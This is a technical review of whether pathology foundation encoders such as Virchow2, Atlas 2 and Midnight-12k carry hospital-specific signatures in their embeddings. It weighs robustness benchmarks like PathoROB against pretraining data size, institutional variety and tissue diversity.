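Virchow poses a problem for the batch argument. Its pretraining data came from a single institution, so recognising the institution is worth log 1, or zero nats. Yet when Grisi and colleagues predicted the medical centre of lymph-node tiles from their nearest neighbours, Virchow's embeddings gave 94.4 per cent accuracy. A version of DINOv2 pretrained on ordinary photographs reached 91.2 per cent, about the same as the least accurate of the 20 pathology encoders. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) used ResNet-50, an older general-purpose image network, to identify which of four hospitals breast-cancer tiles came from, and was correct for 60 per cent of them.

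A network that can describe colour and texture in general can also describe how hospitals differ in them, so an encoder can record a site without being rewarded for telling hospitals apart. Virchow may also have learned to capture variation within one institution, whose slides differ by dye batch and scanner. Features that capture this variation could distinguish other hospitals too.

Lin and colleagues' results support this. They trained a network to recognise TCGA institutions, then used its embeddings to identify, with 95 per cent accuracy, which of three institutions outside TCGA each oesophageal cancer image came from. Removing the reward for site information may therefore not be enough to make an encoder discard it, because the encoder would also have to discard features that it had learned for other purposes.

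### The case for varied data

When many hospitals contribute the same kinds of tissue, tissue and stain can vary independently, and an encoder needs fewer descriptions if it describes them separately. For 40 tissues and 100 stains, it would need 140 descriptions instead of the 4,000 required to cover every combination. A downstream model could then ignore the stain more easily, although a probe could still detect it.

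Zhang's work gives some evidence that site and disease are already partly separable. He trained a small network to transform frozen embeddings so that they still predicted the type of breast cancer but a competing classifier could no longer identify the hospital from them. With UNI, hospital accuracy fell from 78 to 22 per cent, while disease accuracy stayed at 93 per cent. However, the data came from only 80 slides, and the competing classifier may have failed because the network was trained to defeat it. Training a new classifier after the transformation was fixed would better test whether the hospital information was gone.

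Seeing the same kind of tissue under many stains should also help the encoder learn what stays constant, but ordinary DINOv2 training doesn't pair images across stains. Each pair of views comes from one tile, and the loss doesn't directly require hospital A's tumours to resemble hospital B's. Tumours from the two hospitals may still share prototypes if that is the easiest way to describe them, but PLISM-style pairs explicitly match tissue across stains.

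Varied tissue can also make the site less useful for matching. Suppose the encoder recognises tissue well enough to narrow the 1,024 candidates to four. The site can then add at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, however many hospitals there are. If site and tissue are independent, going from five hospitals to 100 raises the site's average contribution from about 1.0 to 1.4 nats, instead of from 1.6 to 4.6 when the encoder captures no tissue information. Once the tissue alone identifies the match, the site adds nothing. So if a larger collection adds organs and diseases as well as hospitals, encoding the site could help less with matching.

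Results on ordinary photographs provide some evidence that variety helps. Oquab and colleagues compared encoders trained on two collections of 142 million images, one sampled at random from the web and the other selected for quality and diversity. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult for image classifiers, the encoder trained on the selected images was right 73.9 per cent of the time, against 59.4 per cent for the other. This test measures how well an encoder recognises objects under difficult conditions, not whether it has discarded information about those conditions.

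### What a larger network could do

Extra capacity could help a model either discard site information or preserve it. A small network may rely on stain because stain is easy to detect, while a larger one can also learn subtle features of cells, such as the shape of a nucleus regardless of its colour. Oquab and colleagues' largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, classified sketches of objects with 62.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 41.2 per cent for their smallest. Presumably the larger model's embeddings still differ between sketches and photographs, but they represent the object well enough for a classifier to identify it.

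A larger network can also detect fainter technical traces, such as those from compression, and a longer embedding has room to store them. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' simulations, embeddings with fewer dimensions than there were content factors kept only a mixture of the content. Embeddings with more dimensions than necessary also stored some style in the surplus, because this helped the embeddings spread out. A longer embedding could therefore strengthen both the biological signal and the site signature.

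### Predictions

The two arguments lead to different predictions for experiments that change one thing at a time:

| Change in pretraining | If matching rewards site information | If variety separates tissue from site |
|---|---|---|
| More hospitals, same number of tiles and mix of tissues | Linear probes identify new hospitals more accurately | Neighbours follow tissue more closely, and probes do no better than before |
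| Each batch from one hospital | Probes become less accurate | Little change |
| More types of tissue, same hospitals | Little change while tissue alone rarely identifies the match | Neighbours follow tissue more closely |

The theory of augmentation also predicts that if developers add slides from the same hospitals without changing how they alter the images, the hospital traces that survive those alterations will remain. If developers strengthen the colour alterations instead, it should be harder to identify hospitals by probing for colour, but still possible using texture and compression.

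A fair test would use hospitals absent from pretraining, each with the same mix of biology. It would also compare embeddings of equal length, because a probe can combine more clues from 1,536 numbers than from 384.

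## Do newer and larger models show weaker signatures?

Newer pathology encoders tend to score better on the robustness index than older ones, but classifiers still identify the hospital from their embeddings about as accurately as before. Benchmarks give conflicting results on whether larger pretraining collections help. The effect of size is hard to isolate, partly because there are few encoders to compare and the larger ones usually also differ in developer, release date and training method.

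### Three encoders and their successors

De Jong and colleagues made the most direct comparison between encoder generations. They tested ten public encoders on 2,000 TCGA tiles from five cancers (breast, colon, liver, stomach and squamous lung) and five sites. Not every site had contributed every cancer, so there were 20 combinations of site and cancer. For each combination, they selected ten slides at random and chose ten tiles per slide, rejecting blank and abnormal-looking tiles by eye.

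The ten encoders include three pairs of a model and its successor. The table shows the results beside the pretraining figures that *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* lists. The accuracies come from logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

| | Phikon → Phikon-v2 | UNI → UNI2-h | Virchow → Virchow2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 40 million → 460 million tiles | 100,000 → over 350,000 slides | 1.5 million → 3.1 million slides |
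| Parameters | 86 million → 300 million | 307 million → about twice as many | 632 million in both |
| 2025 robustness index | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 1.2 |
| Site identified | 98.7% → 99.3% | 95.6% → 96.0% | 93.2% → 95.7% |
| Cancer type identified | 82.9% → 83.0% | 71.3% → 75.4% | 72.7% → 78.6% |

The index rose for UNI and Virchow but fell for Phikon, even though Phikon-v2 was trained on more than eleven times as many tiles as Phikon and has a network over three times as large. Phikon-v2 also did worst in the analysis of misleading neighbours. De Jong and colleagues call these neighbours same-centre confounders when they come from the same site as the misclassified tile.

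The site was no harder to identify from the successor's embeddings in any of the three pairs. The Virchow pair is the most informative because its index improved by far the most, yet the classifier's error rate in naming the site fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. The index may have improved only because the biological signal grew stronger, as in the made-up embedding with 1,000 dimensions. The rise in cancer-type accuracy fits this explanation.

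The increases in site accuracy may be noise, since results varied by about one or two percentage points between test folds. The Virchow accuracies also come from embeddings of 1,280 numbers, half the default length, so the index may have been calculated from a slightly different embedding. But there is no sign that site accuracy decreased, as it would if scaling removed hospital signatures.

Even Virchow2's index is far below the maximum of about 4, as a revised version of the paper acknowledges. Scores tend to cluster around 1, partly because a tile's neighbours include other tiles from its own slide, which share its cancer and its site.

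Encoders that were better for identifying the cancer were usually better for identifying the site too, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two accuracies across the ten encoders. De Jong and colleagues ask whether site features explain the high cancer accuracy. Site alone can't, because there were 100 tiles for each of 20 combinations of cancer and site. A classifier that used only the site would be right 25 per cent of the time, no better than one that always guessed breast cancer. Recognising individual slides would help with both tasks, however, and the paper does not report keeping all of a slide's tiles in the same fold. Phikon's developers also pretrained it on TCGA slides, so its training data probably included slides from the test hospitals.

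A low site accuracy can mean that an encoder's embeddings contain less information of every kind. This seems to be true of SRA_MoCo_v3, a small encoder that De Jong and colleagues also tested, which was trained on a single type of tissue and designed to be robust. Its embeddings revealed the site only 69 per cent of the time, but they revealed the cancer type only 49 per cent of the time, far less often than those of any other encoder.

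*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* compared the same three pairs on a related problem, recognising the individual slide. All nine of its prostate slides came from Radboud, so the test measures differences between patients and between preparations at one hospital. Classifiers named the right slide for 80.7 per cent of tiles with Virchow and 81.0 per cent with Virchow2, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. In both the Phikon and UNI pairs, the figure rose from 84.6 per cent with the older model to 85.0 per cent with its successor. The share of a tile's 50 nearest neighbours that came from its own slide fell in all three pairs, by between 0.7 and 2.6 percentage points. The differences are tiny and nine slides are very few, but the signature was again slightly less prominent in the successors and no harder to recover. The successors were also slightly less accurate than their predecessors at grading cancer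 on slides absent from the classifier's training data.

### Twenty encoders on PathoROB

PathoROB allows a broader comparison. Kömen and colleagues released it in July 2025 and published the study in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. They tested 20 encoders on about 100,000 tiles covering 28 biological classes. According to BIFOLD, linear probes recovered the site with 88 to 98 per cent accuracy across the encoders, so none came close to removing the hospital signature.

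The robustness index varied much more, from 0.463 to 0.877 on the later scale. BIFOLD reports that vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, and larger encoders trained on more diverse data did best. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* quotes a correlation of 0.692 between the size of an encoder's training data and its robustness. This is the strongest published evidence that signatures become less prominent with scale.

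Kömen and colleagues also tested whether a low index is associated with actual classification errors. One of PathoROB's four datasets consists of 94 small sets, each with two classes of tissue from two centres. Sets like these let researchers vary the correlation between disease and hospital, as in the lopsided lymph-node experiment. In one example from BIFOLD, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue. Using more robust encoders or correcting the embeddings afterwards considerably reduced the risk of such errors, but neither eliminated it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that accuracy still dropped when Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with a correction of the embeddings.

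*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports scores for ten individual encoders on three of the datasets. Phikon and Phikon-v2 score almost the same, at 0.476 and 0.469, showing almost none of the decline that de Jong and colleagues found between them. On the lymph nodes, both score below 0.02, which means that almost every informative neighbour matched the hospital and not the disease.

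The lymph node dataset also affects the average more than the others do, because scores vary most on it. The ten encoders range from 0.01 to 0.86 on lymph nodes, but only from 0.62 to 0.86 on TCGA and from 0.75 to 0.96 on oesophageal cancer. Midnight-12k scores higher than H-optimus-0 on both TCGA and the oesophageal data, but its average is lower, 0.76 against 0.81, because of the lymph nodes. Whether larger encoders look more robust on average therefore depends heavily on one kind of tissue from five Dutch centres.

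### A study that finds no gain from more data

Zhang, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, reach a different conclusion about scale. They test encoders on triplets of tiles: a reference, a tile of the same tissue class from a different institution, and a tile of a different class from the reference's institution. An encoder gets a triplet right if it places the same-class tile closer to the reference than the other tile. An embedding unrelated to class or institution would be right half the time, and a lower score means that institution usually outweighs tissue class.

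The five pathology encoders scored 40 to 64 per cent on lymph nodes from CAMELYON16, 18 to 44 per cent on lung cancers from TCGA, and 45 to 57 per cent on breast cancers from a third dataset. They scored much higher when all three tiles came from one institution (63 to 69 per cent on the lung cancers, for example), so most of the difficulty came from changing the institution.

Zhang and colleagues then plotted accuracy against the size of each encoder's training data and saw no improvement. They suspect that the learning objective is responsible. Four of the five encoders also appear in the PathoROB results above:

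| Encoder | Pretraining slides | PathoROB index, lymph nodes | PathoROB index, TCGA | Triplets right, lymph nodes | Triplets right, TCGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 64% | 36% |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 61% | 31% |
| H-optimus-0 | over 500,000 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 40% | 18% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.80 | 0.82 | 63% | 44% |

On PathoROB's lymph node data, the index rises with each increase in the number of pretraining slides. On its TCGA data, Midnight-12k does best despite having the fewest slides, though its developers pretrained it on TCGA, which may have helped. The triplets show no steady trend on either dataset.

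Four or five encoders are too few to show that scale makes no difference. With five, an ordinary correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a correlation as strong as PathoROB's could easily be missed. The training set sizes also aren't all in the same unit, because the fifth encoder, CONCH v1.5, was trained on 1.26 million image-caption pairs.

Some of the study's other results support its conclusion. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test within three collections, taking the matching tile from a different slide instead of a different institution. On two collections of breast cancers, the five encoders scored almost the same, at 44 to 46 per cent on one and 19 to 23 per cent on the other, although Virchow2 was trained on about 250 times as many slides as Midnight-12k. In the test across institutions on the TCGA lung cancers, Virchow2 scored 44 per cent, the same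 as ResNet-50 and the original DINOv2, which were both trained on ordinary photographs.

The study's title compares the encoders with multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text. These models got up to 73 per cent of the lymph-node triplets and up to 59 per cent of the lung triplets right, so the images evidently contain enough information to do better than the encoders did. But Zhang and colleagues told these models to focus on cells and tissue architecture and to ignore staining. The encoders had no such instruction, and their distances give every dimension a fixed weight. When the researchers asked the models only which tile was more similar, the best reported lymph-node score was 67 per cent, still slightly above the best encoder's 64.

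### How one encoder can pass and fail

H-optimus-0 has a respectable index of 0.70 on PathoROB's lymph nodes but gets only 40 per cent of the lymph-node triplets right. The gap is surprising because both tests compare the effects of tissue and hospital. It may be because the index uses only a tile's nearest neighbours, while the triplets use tiles drawn at random from the whole class.

In a hypothetical embedding, tumour and normal tissue each come in ten finer patterns, such as densely packed or scattered cells. The squared distance between two tiles grows by 16 if their patterns differ, by 9 if their hospitals differ, and by 4 if one is tumour and the other normal. A tumour tile's closest informative neighbours have the same pattern but come from the other hospital, at a squared distance of 9. Normal tiles from its own hospital differ in both pattern and tissue type, so they are at 16 +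 4, or 20. If there are enough tiles of each pattern to fill the neighbourhood, the index is a perfect 1.

However, a random tumour tile from the other hospital has a different pattern nine times out of ten. It is then at 16 + 9, or 25, and the normal tile from the reference's own hospital is closer, so the same embedding would get only 10 per cent of triplets right. The index would be the better measure for image search, where only the closest matches matter, but the triplets would probably be more relevant for a classifier that compares each tile with the average of a class.

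Nobody has tested whether this explains H-optimus-0's results. The studies also measured distance differently. PathoROB uses the angle between embeddings, while Zhang and colleagues used straight-line distance, which also depends on the embeddings' lengths. Their 600 lung triplets came from only 30 slides, ten per institution, so a few unusual slides could have affected many of the answers.

### Skin tumours from two hospitals

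In the skin-tumour study by Meseguer and colleagues, Virchow2 was the largest of the eight encoders and had the most pretraining data. It was also the most accurate at distinguishing six tumour types, reaching 87 per cent with a trained classifier, nearly four points ahead of the next best. But its hospital signature was only the fourth weakest, with a silhouette score of 0.30. Two vision-language models, KEEP and CONCH, had weaker signatures, with scores of 0.03 and 0.10.

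The ranking depends somewhat on the measure. Meseguer and colleagues also calculated the 2025 robustness index, on which Virchow2 rose to third. CHIEF, a small image-only encoder that had just beaten it on the silhouette, fell to fifth. CHIEF's embeddings apparently mix the two hospitals fairly well in a two-dimensional map but don't group the tumours particularly well.

All eight encoders scored between 0.58 and 0.84 on that index. A score below 1 doesn't mean that site outweighed biology here, as it would on de Jong and colleagues' data, because this dataset has two hospitals and six tumour types. A randomly chosen neighbour shares the hospital about 51 per cent of the time and the tumour type about 20 per cent of the time, so an embedding of pure noise would score about 0.4. An embedding that grouped the tumours perfectly by type and mixed the hospitals would score about 2.

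Meseguer and colleagues take Virchow2's accuracy as a sign that scaling up data and networks helps. Their results support this for diagnosis, but give much less support to the idea that scale weakens the hospital signature. CONCH had 90 million parameters to Virchow2's 632 million, yet its silhouette score was only a third of Virchow2's.

### What a correlation between encoders can show

The skin-tumour results also show how much such comparisons can depend on a single encoder. Across the eight encoders, the rank correlation between the amount of pretraining data and silhouette score is 0.19, close to none. PLIP, whose developers collected its images from Twitter, is an outlier with the least data and the strongest hospital signature. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.79, which would suggest that encoders trained on more data separate the hospitals more strongly.

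KEEP and CONCH had the least training data of the seven encoders and the weakest signatures, but they were also trained on text. A pathologist's caption usually describes the tissue and not the scanner, so matching images to captions does less to make an encoder record the site. This difference in training method can easily be mistaken for an effect of dataset size, so we can't conclude from these results that more data strengthens signatures.

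PathoROB's correlation of 0.692 is based on 20 encoders, so it is more reliable. Still, even if the encoders were independent, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 0.35 to 0.87. They are probably not independent, because developers reuse data and code across models. If the 20 encoders carried only as much information as 12 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 0.2 to 0.9. A positive relationship seems likely, but its strength is uncertain.

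A bigger problem is that size changes along with other factors, because developers with more slides tend to train later, use larger networks and adopt newer methods. Phikon-v2 differs from Phikon in training algorithm, data and size. *Atlas 2* (2026) continues the pattern, with 5.5 million slides and a network of 2 billion parameters.

Partial correlation gives an idea of how much this could matter. It estimates how closely two quantities, *x* and *y*, are related once a third, *z*, is held constant:

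*r*(*xy*, given *z*) = (*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) / √[(1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)]

Differences in the quality of training methods could explain some or all of the published correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and the robustness index. If method quality could be measured and had a correlation of 0.6 with both data and robustness, controlling for it would reduce the 0.69 to 0.52. With correlations of 0.8 it would fall to 0.14, and with 0.83 to about zero. Nobody knows the true values, so the amount of data may have a substantial effect on robustness or almost none.

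The correlation among image-only encoders could also be stronger than 0.69. Vision-language models did well on PathoROB despite generally training on fewer images than other encoders, so including them may weaken the overall correlation.

Comparing an encoder with its successor keeps the developer the same, but three pairs provide little evidence. Even if successors were equally likely to be better or worse, there would be a 50% chance that at least two of the three were better.

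Fine-tuning experiments give a better reason to doubt that the amount of pretraining data limits the index. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* raised Prov-GigaPath's average from 0.62 to 0.89 by training the existing encoder further. That is slightly above the 0.86 of the unmodified Virchow2, which was pretrained on 3.1 million slides. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, gains ranged from 0.05 to 0.37, and encoders that had started far apart converged at about 0.9 without millions of additional slides.

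## Do more institutions help more than more slides?

The published comparisons do not show that adding institutions weakens hospital signatures more than adding slides does. On the lymph-node data, where encoders differ most, the robustness index follows the number of slides fairly closely but hardly follows the number of institutions. However, the number of institutions is a poor measure of how varied the slides are, and developers rarely publish a better one.

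### The pretraining collections

The table below covers eleven encoders. *A whole-slide foundation model for digital pathology from real-world data* (Xu, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) describes the slides used to train Prov-GigaPath, and *Atlas 2* describes those used to train the encoder of the same name. Most of the other figures are second-hand, from Bioptimus, which develops the H-optimus encoders, and from the supplement to *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025). "Not stated" means that none of these sources gives the figure, though the developer may have published it elsewhere.

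| Encoder | Slides | Patients | Source of the slides | Scanner types | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100,000 | Not stated | Massachusetts General Hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital, and GTEx (a public tissue collection) | Not stated | 307 million |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | Under 350,000 | Not stated | Not stated | 681 million |
| Virchow | 1.5 million | 120,000 | Memorial Sloan Kettering | Not stated | 632 million |
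| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 225,000 | Memorial Sloan Kettering and unnamed institutions worldwide | Not stated | 632 million |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 | Over 30,000 | 28 cancer centres in one US network | Not stated | 1.1 billion |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | Under 58,000 | Includes TCGA; full list not stated | Not stated | 307 million |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | Not stated | TCGA only | Not stated | Not stated |
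| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | About 333,000 | Undisclosed (proprietary) | Not stated | 1.1 billion |
| H-optimus-1 | Over 1 million | Over 800,000 | Over 4,000 clinical centres | 3 | 1.1 billion |
| Atlas | Not stated | 490,000 | Not stated; Mayo Clinic and Charité were among the developers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Atlas 2 | 5.5 million | Not stated | Charité, LMU Munich and Mayo Clinic | "Broad diversity", no count | 2 billion |

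### What counts as an institution

A referral centre often receives slides that other hospitals prepared, for example when a patient wants a second opinion, so its collection can include the work of many laboratories. If the centre scans the outside slides itself, the staining varies while the scanner stays the same. Memorial Sloan Kettering, Mayo Clinic and Charité all treat referred patients, but the descriptions of Virchow's and Atlas 2's slides don't include the number that came from elsewhere.

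The number of hospitals in a large network can overstate how much their slides vary. Providence, the network that supplied Prov-GigaPath's slides, has 28 cancer centres, but they may buy the same dyes, follow the same protocols or send tissue to a shared laboratory. In that case the encoder's training slides would include far fewer than 28 styles of preparation.

A dataset can also vary more in staining than in scanning. Bioptimus collected H-optimus-1's training slides from more than 4,000 centres but used only three types of scanner. The encoder could therefore learn from many examples of the same kind of tissue under different stains, but few through different optics.

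Extra slides from the same patient probably add little technical variety, because one laboratory usually prepares them all. Neidlinger and colleagues report in their supplement an average of 12.4 slides per patient for Virchow, 5.7 for Prov-GigaPath and 1.5 for H-optimus-0. Virchow's training set has about three times as many slides as H-optimus-0's but about a third as many patients.

### Three institutions and the highest score

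Aignostics, a German company, developed Atlas 2 with the three hospitals that supplied its slides. In January 2026 the developers compared it with other large encoders on three PathoROB datasets. The scores below use the later version of the robustness index.

| Encoder | Slides | Lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 2 | 5.5 million | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 |
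| H-optimus-0 | Over 500,000 | 0.705 | 0.812 | 0.918 |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 | 0.382 | 0.737 | 0.746 |
| UNI | 100,000 | 0.145 | 0.747 | 0.902 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58,000 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 |
| Atlas | Not stated | 0.785 | 0.826 | 0.938 |

Atlas 2 came first on all three. Its largest gain was on lymph nodes, where 6 per cent of informative neighbours matched the hospital but not the tissue, compared with 20 per cent for Virchow2. On the oesophageal data, where Virchow2 was already close to the maximum, the share fell only from 4.6 to 3.6 per cent.

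An encoder can evidently reach a high index with slides from only three institutions. Variety may still matter, because three large archives can contain many dye batches, several scanners and slides from outside laboratories. Atlas 2 also used tiles extracted at four magnifications.

The first Atlas is the natural comparison because much of the team is the same. Between the two versions, the lymph-node index rose from 0.785 to 0.940. If the first version used slides only from Mayo Clinic and Charité, the second added one institution, LMU Munich. One extra hospital seems unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The developers also added slides, enlarged the network and changed the training method, and they don't report testing these changes separately.

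For the eight encoders with known slide counts, the rank correlation between slide count and index is 0.86 on lymph nodes, 0.48 on TCGA and 0.55 on oesophageal cancer. Without Midnight-12k, the correlations rise to 1.00, 0.96 and 0.86. The encoders also differ in age, size and training method, any of which could explain the pattern.

### Slides against institutions

Grisi and colleagues made a broader comparison of 20 encoders. Slide counts are available for twelve of the image-only ones. On the lymph-node data, nine of those twelve rank in the same order by slide count as by robustness index, from Virchow2 (0.81) and Virchow (0.75) down to Phikon-v2 (0.02) and Phikon (0.01).

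The other three models don't fit at all. Midnight-12k scored 0.48, much better than its 12,000 slides would suggest. Hibou-B and Hibou-L scored 0.06 and 0.01, although their developers used over 1.1 million slides from about 306,000 patients, so a large collection doesn't guarantee a high index. With these three included, the rank correlation is about 0.6.

The number of institutions explains the scores less well than the number of slides. Virchow, trained on slides from one institution, scored 0.75 on lymph nodes, while H-optimus-1, trained on slides from more than 4,000 centres, scored 0.66. Virchow's higher score fits its slide count, which was about 50% larger.

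These two scores rest on only 26 and 17 per cent of the tiles, so Grisi and colleagues' distance margin, which covers every tile, is a useful check. For each tile, let *d*₁ be the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from other hospitals, and *d*₂ the average distance to the five nearest tiles of the other class from the same hospital. The margin is

(*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

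which is positive when tissue matters more than hospital. The median was 0.16 for Virchow and 0.08 for H-optimus-1, so Virchow still did better on a typical tile. For both encoders, the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for about 22 per cent of tiles. But H-optimus-1 did slightly better on its most hospital-dominated tenth, with an average margin of −0.14 against Virchow's −0.18. If thousands of institutions brought a large benefit, it should be easier to see than this.

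H-optimus-1 and its predecessor also provide evidence against the slide-count explanation. Both networks have 1.1 billion parameters, but Bioptimus trained the newer one on roughly twice as many slides, from more than twice as many patients. The lymph-node index barely changed, from 0.659 to 0.664. Votes among neighbouring tiles identified the medical centre slightly more often, in 97.8 per cent of cases, up from 96.5. But the hospital matters at least as much as the tissue for fewer of the newer encoder's tiles (22 per cent, down from 32), so the extra data may have helped some of the weaker cases.

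Virchow2's developers added slides from institutions around the world to a collection from a single institution. The index rose from 0.75 to 0.81, but neighbour votes identified the centre at least as often as before. The developers also doubled the number of slides, used more magnifications and modified DINOv2, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the new institutions.

Xu and colleagues compared two collections in a more controlled way, by training the same architecture once on the Providence slides and once on TCGA. They then used each version to predict mutations in five genes from TCGA lung-cancer slides. The Providence version did substantially better, although TCGA includes far more institutions and supplied the test slides. Providence had more than five times as many tiles, from more than twice as many patients. Xu and colleagues credit the quality of the data, but the quantity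 could also explain the result. The test measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show which version had the stronger hospital signature.

Grisi and colleagues' comparison with ordinary photographs is perhaps the most awkward result for both explanations. A version of DINOv2 trained on photographs, not slides, had a lymph-node index of 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. It was slightly worse than all of them at recognising tumour, but its index suggests that pretraining on slides can make the hospital more prominent relative to the tissue.

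### How 12,000 public slides did so well

In the *Atlas 2* comparison, Midnight-12k beat UNI2-h and H-optimus-0 on both the TCGA and the oesophageal data, though those models were trained on roughly 30 and 40 times as many slides. It also beat Virchow2 on TCGA.

Midnight-12k's slides came from TCGA, to which more than 140 institutions contributed. That might explain its result, if a small collection from many institutions is better than a large one from a few. But other encoders trained only on TCGA did much worse. The table shows the scores that *Atlas 2* reports for Midnight-12k, Phikon and an earlier encoder from the company Kaiko.

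| Encoder trained only on TCGA | Slides | Lymph nodes | TCGA | Oesophageal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.011 | 0.623 | 0.795 |
| Kaiko ViT-B/8 | 29,000 | 0.147 | 0.763 | 0.896 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 |

Kaiko's encoder had more than twice as many slides as Midnight-12k, from the same archive, and still scored lower on every dataset. Neither the number of slides nor the range of institutions in TCGA can easily explain that. The likelier causes are the training method, the size of the network and the choice of slides within the archive. (Phikon's 6,000 slides covered only 16 cancer types, so they may also have come from fewer institutions.)

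Fine-tuning also raised the index without any change to the original collection. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* found that the gains were largest on lymph nodes, the dataset where differences between collections had seemed to matter most.

Midnight-12k may also have had an advantage on the TCGA test because its developers trained it on the same archive. Grisi and colleagues ranked it first by median distance margin on both TCGA and oesophageal cancer, but seventh on lymph nodes. Their analysis of the slides' origins suggests that overlap between training and test data contributed to the TCGA result, but it can't be the whole explanation because Phikon and Phikon-v2 were also trained on TCGA slides and gained no comparable advantage.

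This problem is less likely to affect the lymph-node data. Grisi and colleagues found that, among the encoders in their study with disclosed training data, only GPFM had used these slides. Midnight-12k's score of 0.48 on these data is probably a fairer guide to how it handles unfamiliar hospitals. That score is still better than those of Prov-GigaPath and UNI, which were trained on many more slides.

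### Familiar hospitals and a familiar benchmark

An encoder can learn a hospital's staining without having seen the test slides. Charité supplied some of Atlas 2's pretraining slides and may also have contributed to the oesophageal dataset. The 2023 study that produced the dataset lists an S. Schallenberg as an author, and *Atlas 2* lists Simon Schallenberg of Charité. If they are the same person, Charité probably contributed to the dataset, though shared authorship doesn't prove it.

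This overlap could push the score either way. Training on many tissues with Charité's stain could help an encoder represent tissue and stain separately, or it could make Charité's slides easier to recognise. The effect on the comparison with Virchow2 is limited because Atlas 2 leads by only 0.01 on this dataset. Atlas 2 leads by 0.14 on the lymph node slides, which came from Dutch hospitals, while its pretraining slides came from Germany and the United States.

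A more serious concern is that Atlas 2's developers tested their encoder on PathoROB, a benchmark that some of them had helped create. Maximilian Alber, Jonas Dippel, Lukas Ruff, Frederick Klauschen and Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote both *Atlas 2* and the PathoROB study by Kömen and colleagues. PathoROB had been public for about six months when *Atlas 2* appeared. Developers who know a benchmark well can choose the training settings that do best on it, even if they never train on the test slides. Neidlinger and colleagues warn of a high potential for bias when developers evaluate their encoders on tasks they chose themselves.

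Grisi and colleagues' lymph-node scores for Midnight-12k and Phikon-v2 match those in *Atlas 2* to three decimal places, and the largest difference for any encoder in the large-model comparison is 0.05. Atlas 2's developers therefore seem to have tested their competitors fairly. But Grisi and colleagues did not test Atlas 2 itself, so their study can't confirm its score of 0.94.

Atlas 2 also did well on a benchmark based on PLISM, the collection of repeated scans, scoring 64.5 out of 100 compared with 52.2 for H-optimus-0 and 46.4 for Virchow2. Two much smaller encoders distilled from Atlas 2 scored even higher. Owkin, which developed Phikon, hosts the benchmark's code. Doing well on another company's benchmark makes it less likely that Atlas 2's PathoROB result comes only from tuning to PathoROB, although Atlas 2's developers ran this test themselves too.

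Independent testing will matter more as developers adopt the benchmark. BIFOLD reports that the developers of GenBio-PathFM, a newer encoder, publish its PathoROB scores alongside its accuracy. Grisi and colleagues independently measured its lymph-node index at 0.84, the highest of the 20 encoders they tested.

### Diversity of tissue and diversity of sites

Neidlinger and colleagues write that their results suggest "data diversity outweighs data volume". They tested 19 encoders on 31 tasks, such as predicting mutations and classifying tumours, using slides from 6,818 patients. They compared accuracy with the number of slides, patients and "tissue sites" in the pretraining data. A tissue site here is a part of the body, such as the lung or colon, rather than a hospital.

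Even for accuracy, the evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Larger and more diverse collections went with better results, but only two of the nine correlations were statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Both were on tasks about the appearance of tissue, where accuracy correlated with the number of tissue sites (0.74) and the number of patients (0.73). Because these correlations are nearly equal, it is hard to separate diversity from volume. Neidlinger and colleagues also recommend varied data sources, but they did not measure how many hospitals had supplied the slides.

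Their supplement also gives diversity scores for four collections. The main one is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of slides from tissue type *i*. (The published figures fit base-2 logarithms.) Entropy is 0 if every slide shows the same type of tissue and rises as the slides spread more evenly over more types. Raising 2 to the power *H* gives the number of equally common tissue types that would produce the same score.

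| Encoder | Source of the slides | Tissue entropy | Equivalent number of tissue types | Lymph-node index (Grisi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | Three named sources | 4.03 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Virchow2 | Several institutions | 3.97 | 16 | 0.81 |
| Virchow | One institution | 3.31 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 28 centres | 2.21 | 5 | 0.38 |

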